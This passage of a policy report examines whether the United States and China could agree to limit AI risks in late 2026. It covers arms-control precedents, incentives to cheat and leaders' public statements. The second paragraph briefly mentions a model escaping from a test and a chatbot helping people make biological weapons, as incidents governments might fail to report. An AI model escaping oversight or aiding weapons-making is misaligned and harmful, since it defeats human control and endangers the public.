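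Rivals have made such agreements before. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments that feared nuclear war later accepted unprecedented international inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could have won the Cold War by hiding a few banned missiles. A hidden AI project might give a country a much larger advantage.

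Cheating on many AI duties also brings little strategic advantage. A country gains no decisive lead by failing to report that a model escaped from a test, or by neglecting to check whether a public chatbot helps people make biological weapons, and its own citizens may be the first to suffer. The balance of gains and losses for such duties resembles that in trade and environmental agreements, so modest penalties and technical help could work. However, a government may withhold a report that would reveal military capabilities, however small the formal duty is.

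The two leading powers, the United States and China, deal with each other constantly. Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their governments were also negotiating over tariffs, farm goods and minerals, so one caught cheating on AI could lose concessions in all of these talks. Finke points out that the value of a good reputation depends on whether countries with advanced AI still gain much from trading with countries without it. Reputation also matters less to a government that expects to win soon, because keeping its word is worthwhile only if it expects a long rivalry with many more rounds of bargaining.

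### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

In public, neither government treated losing control of AI as the greater danger. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump dismissed the fears about AI as a "hoax" in September 2026, as some American technology leaders called for a slowdown. At the end of his Washington summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." Three days later, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies.

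China's foreign ministry responded to the calls for a slowdown by criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." Its commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize computing power, Common Dreams reports. Chinese regulators took the danger more seriously than these statements suggest. In an updated safety framework, the country's cyberspace regulator stressed the need to watch for AI progress that might outrun human control, Mint notes.

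The summit did produce the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

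Rediff, citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi told Trump at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but that the technology needed careful watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

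Xi's words sound closer to support for an agreement, but every government can endorse the goal of human control, and China has not offered to limit training. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that regulation should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. Gao does not set policy, but his view is consistent with the foreign ministry's.

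Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump in September to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, citing the 1987 missile treaty as a precedent. Chang Jun Yan, a military scholar in Singapore, told the BBC that an AI deal between Washington and Beijing would be "next to impossible" because both governments regard the technology as a core security interest.

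Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made by AI is narrower than a limit on AI development. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. That probably made it easier to accept, since either government could keep the promise without slowing its training of AI models.
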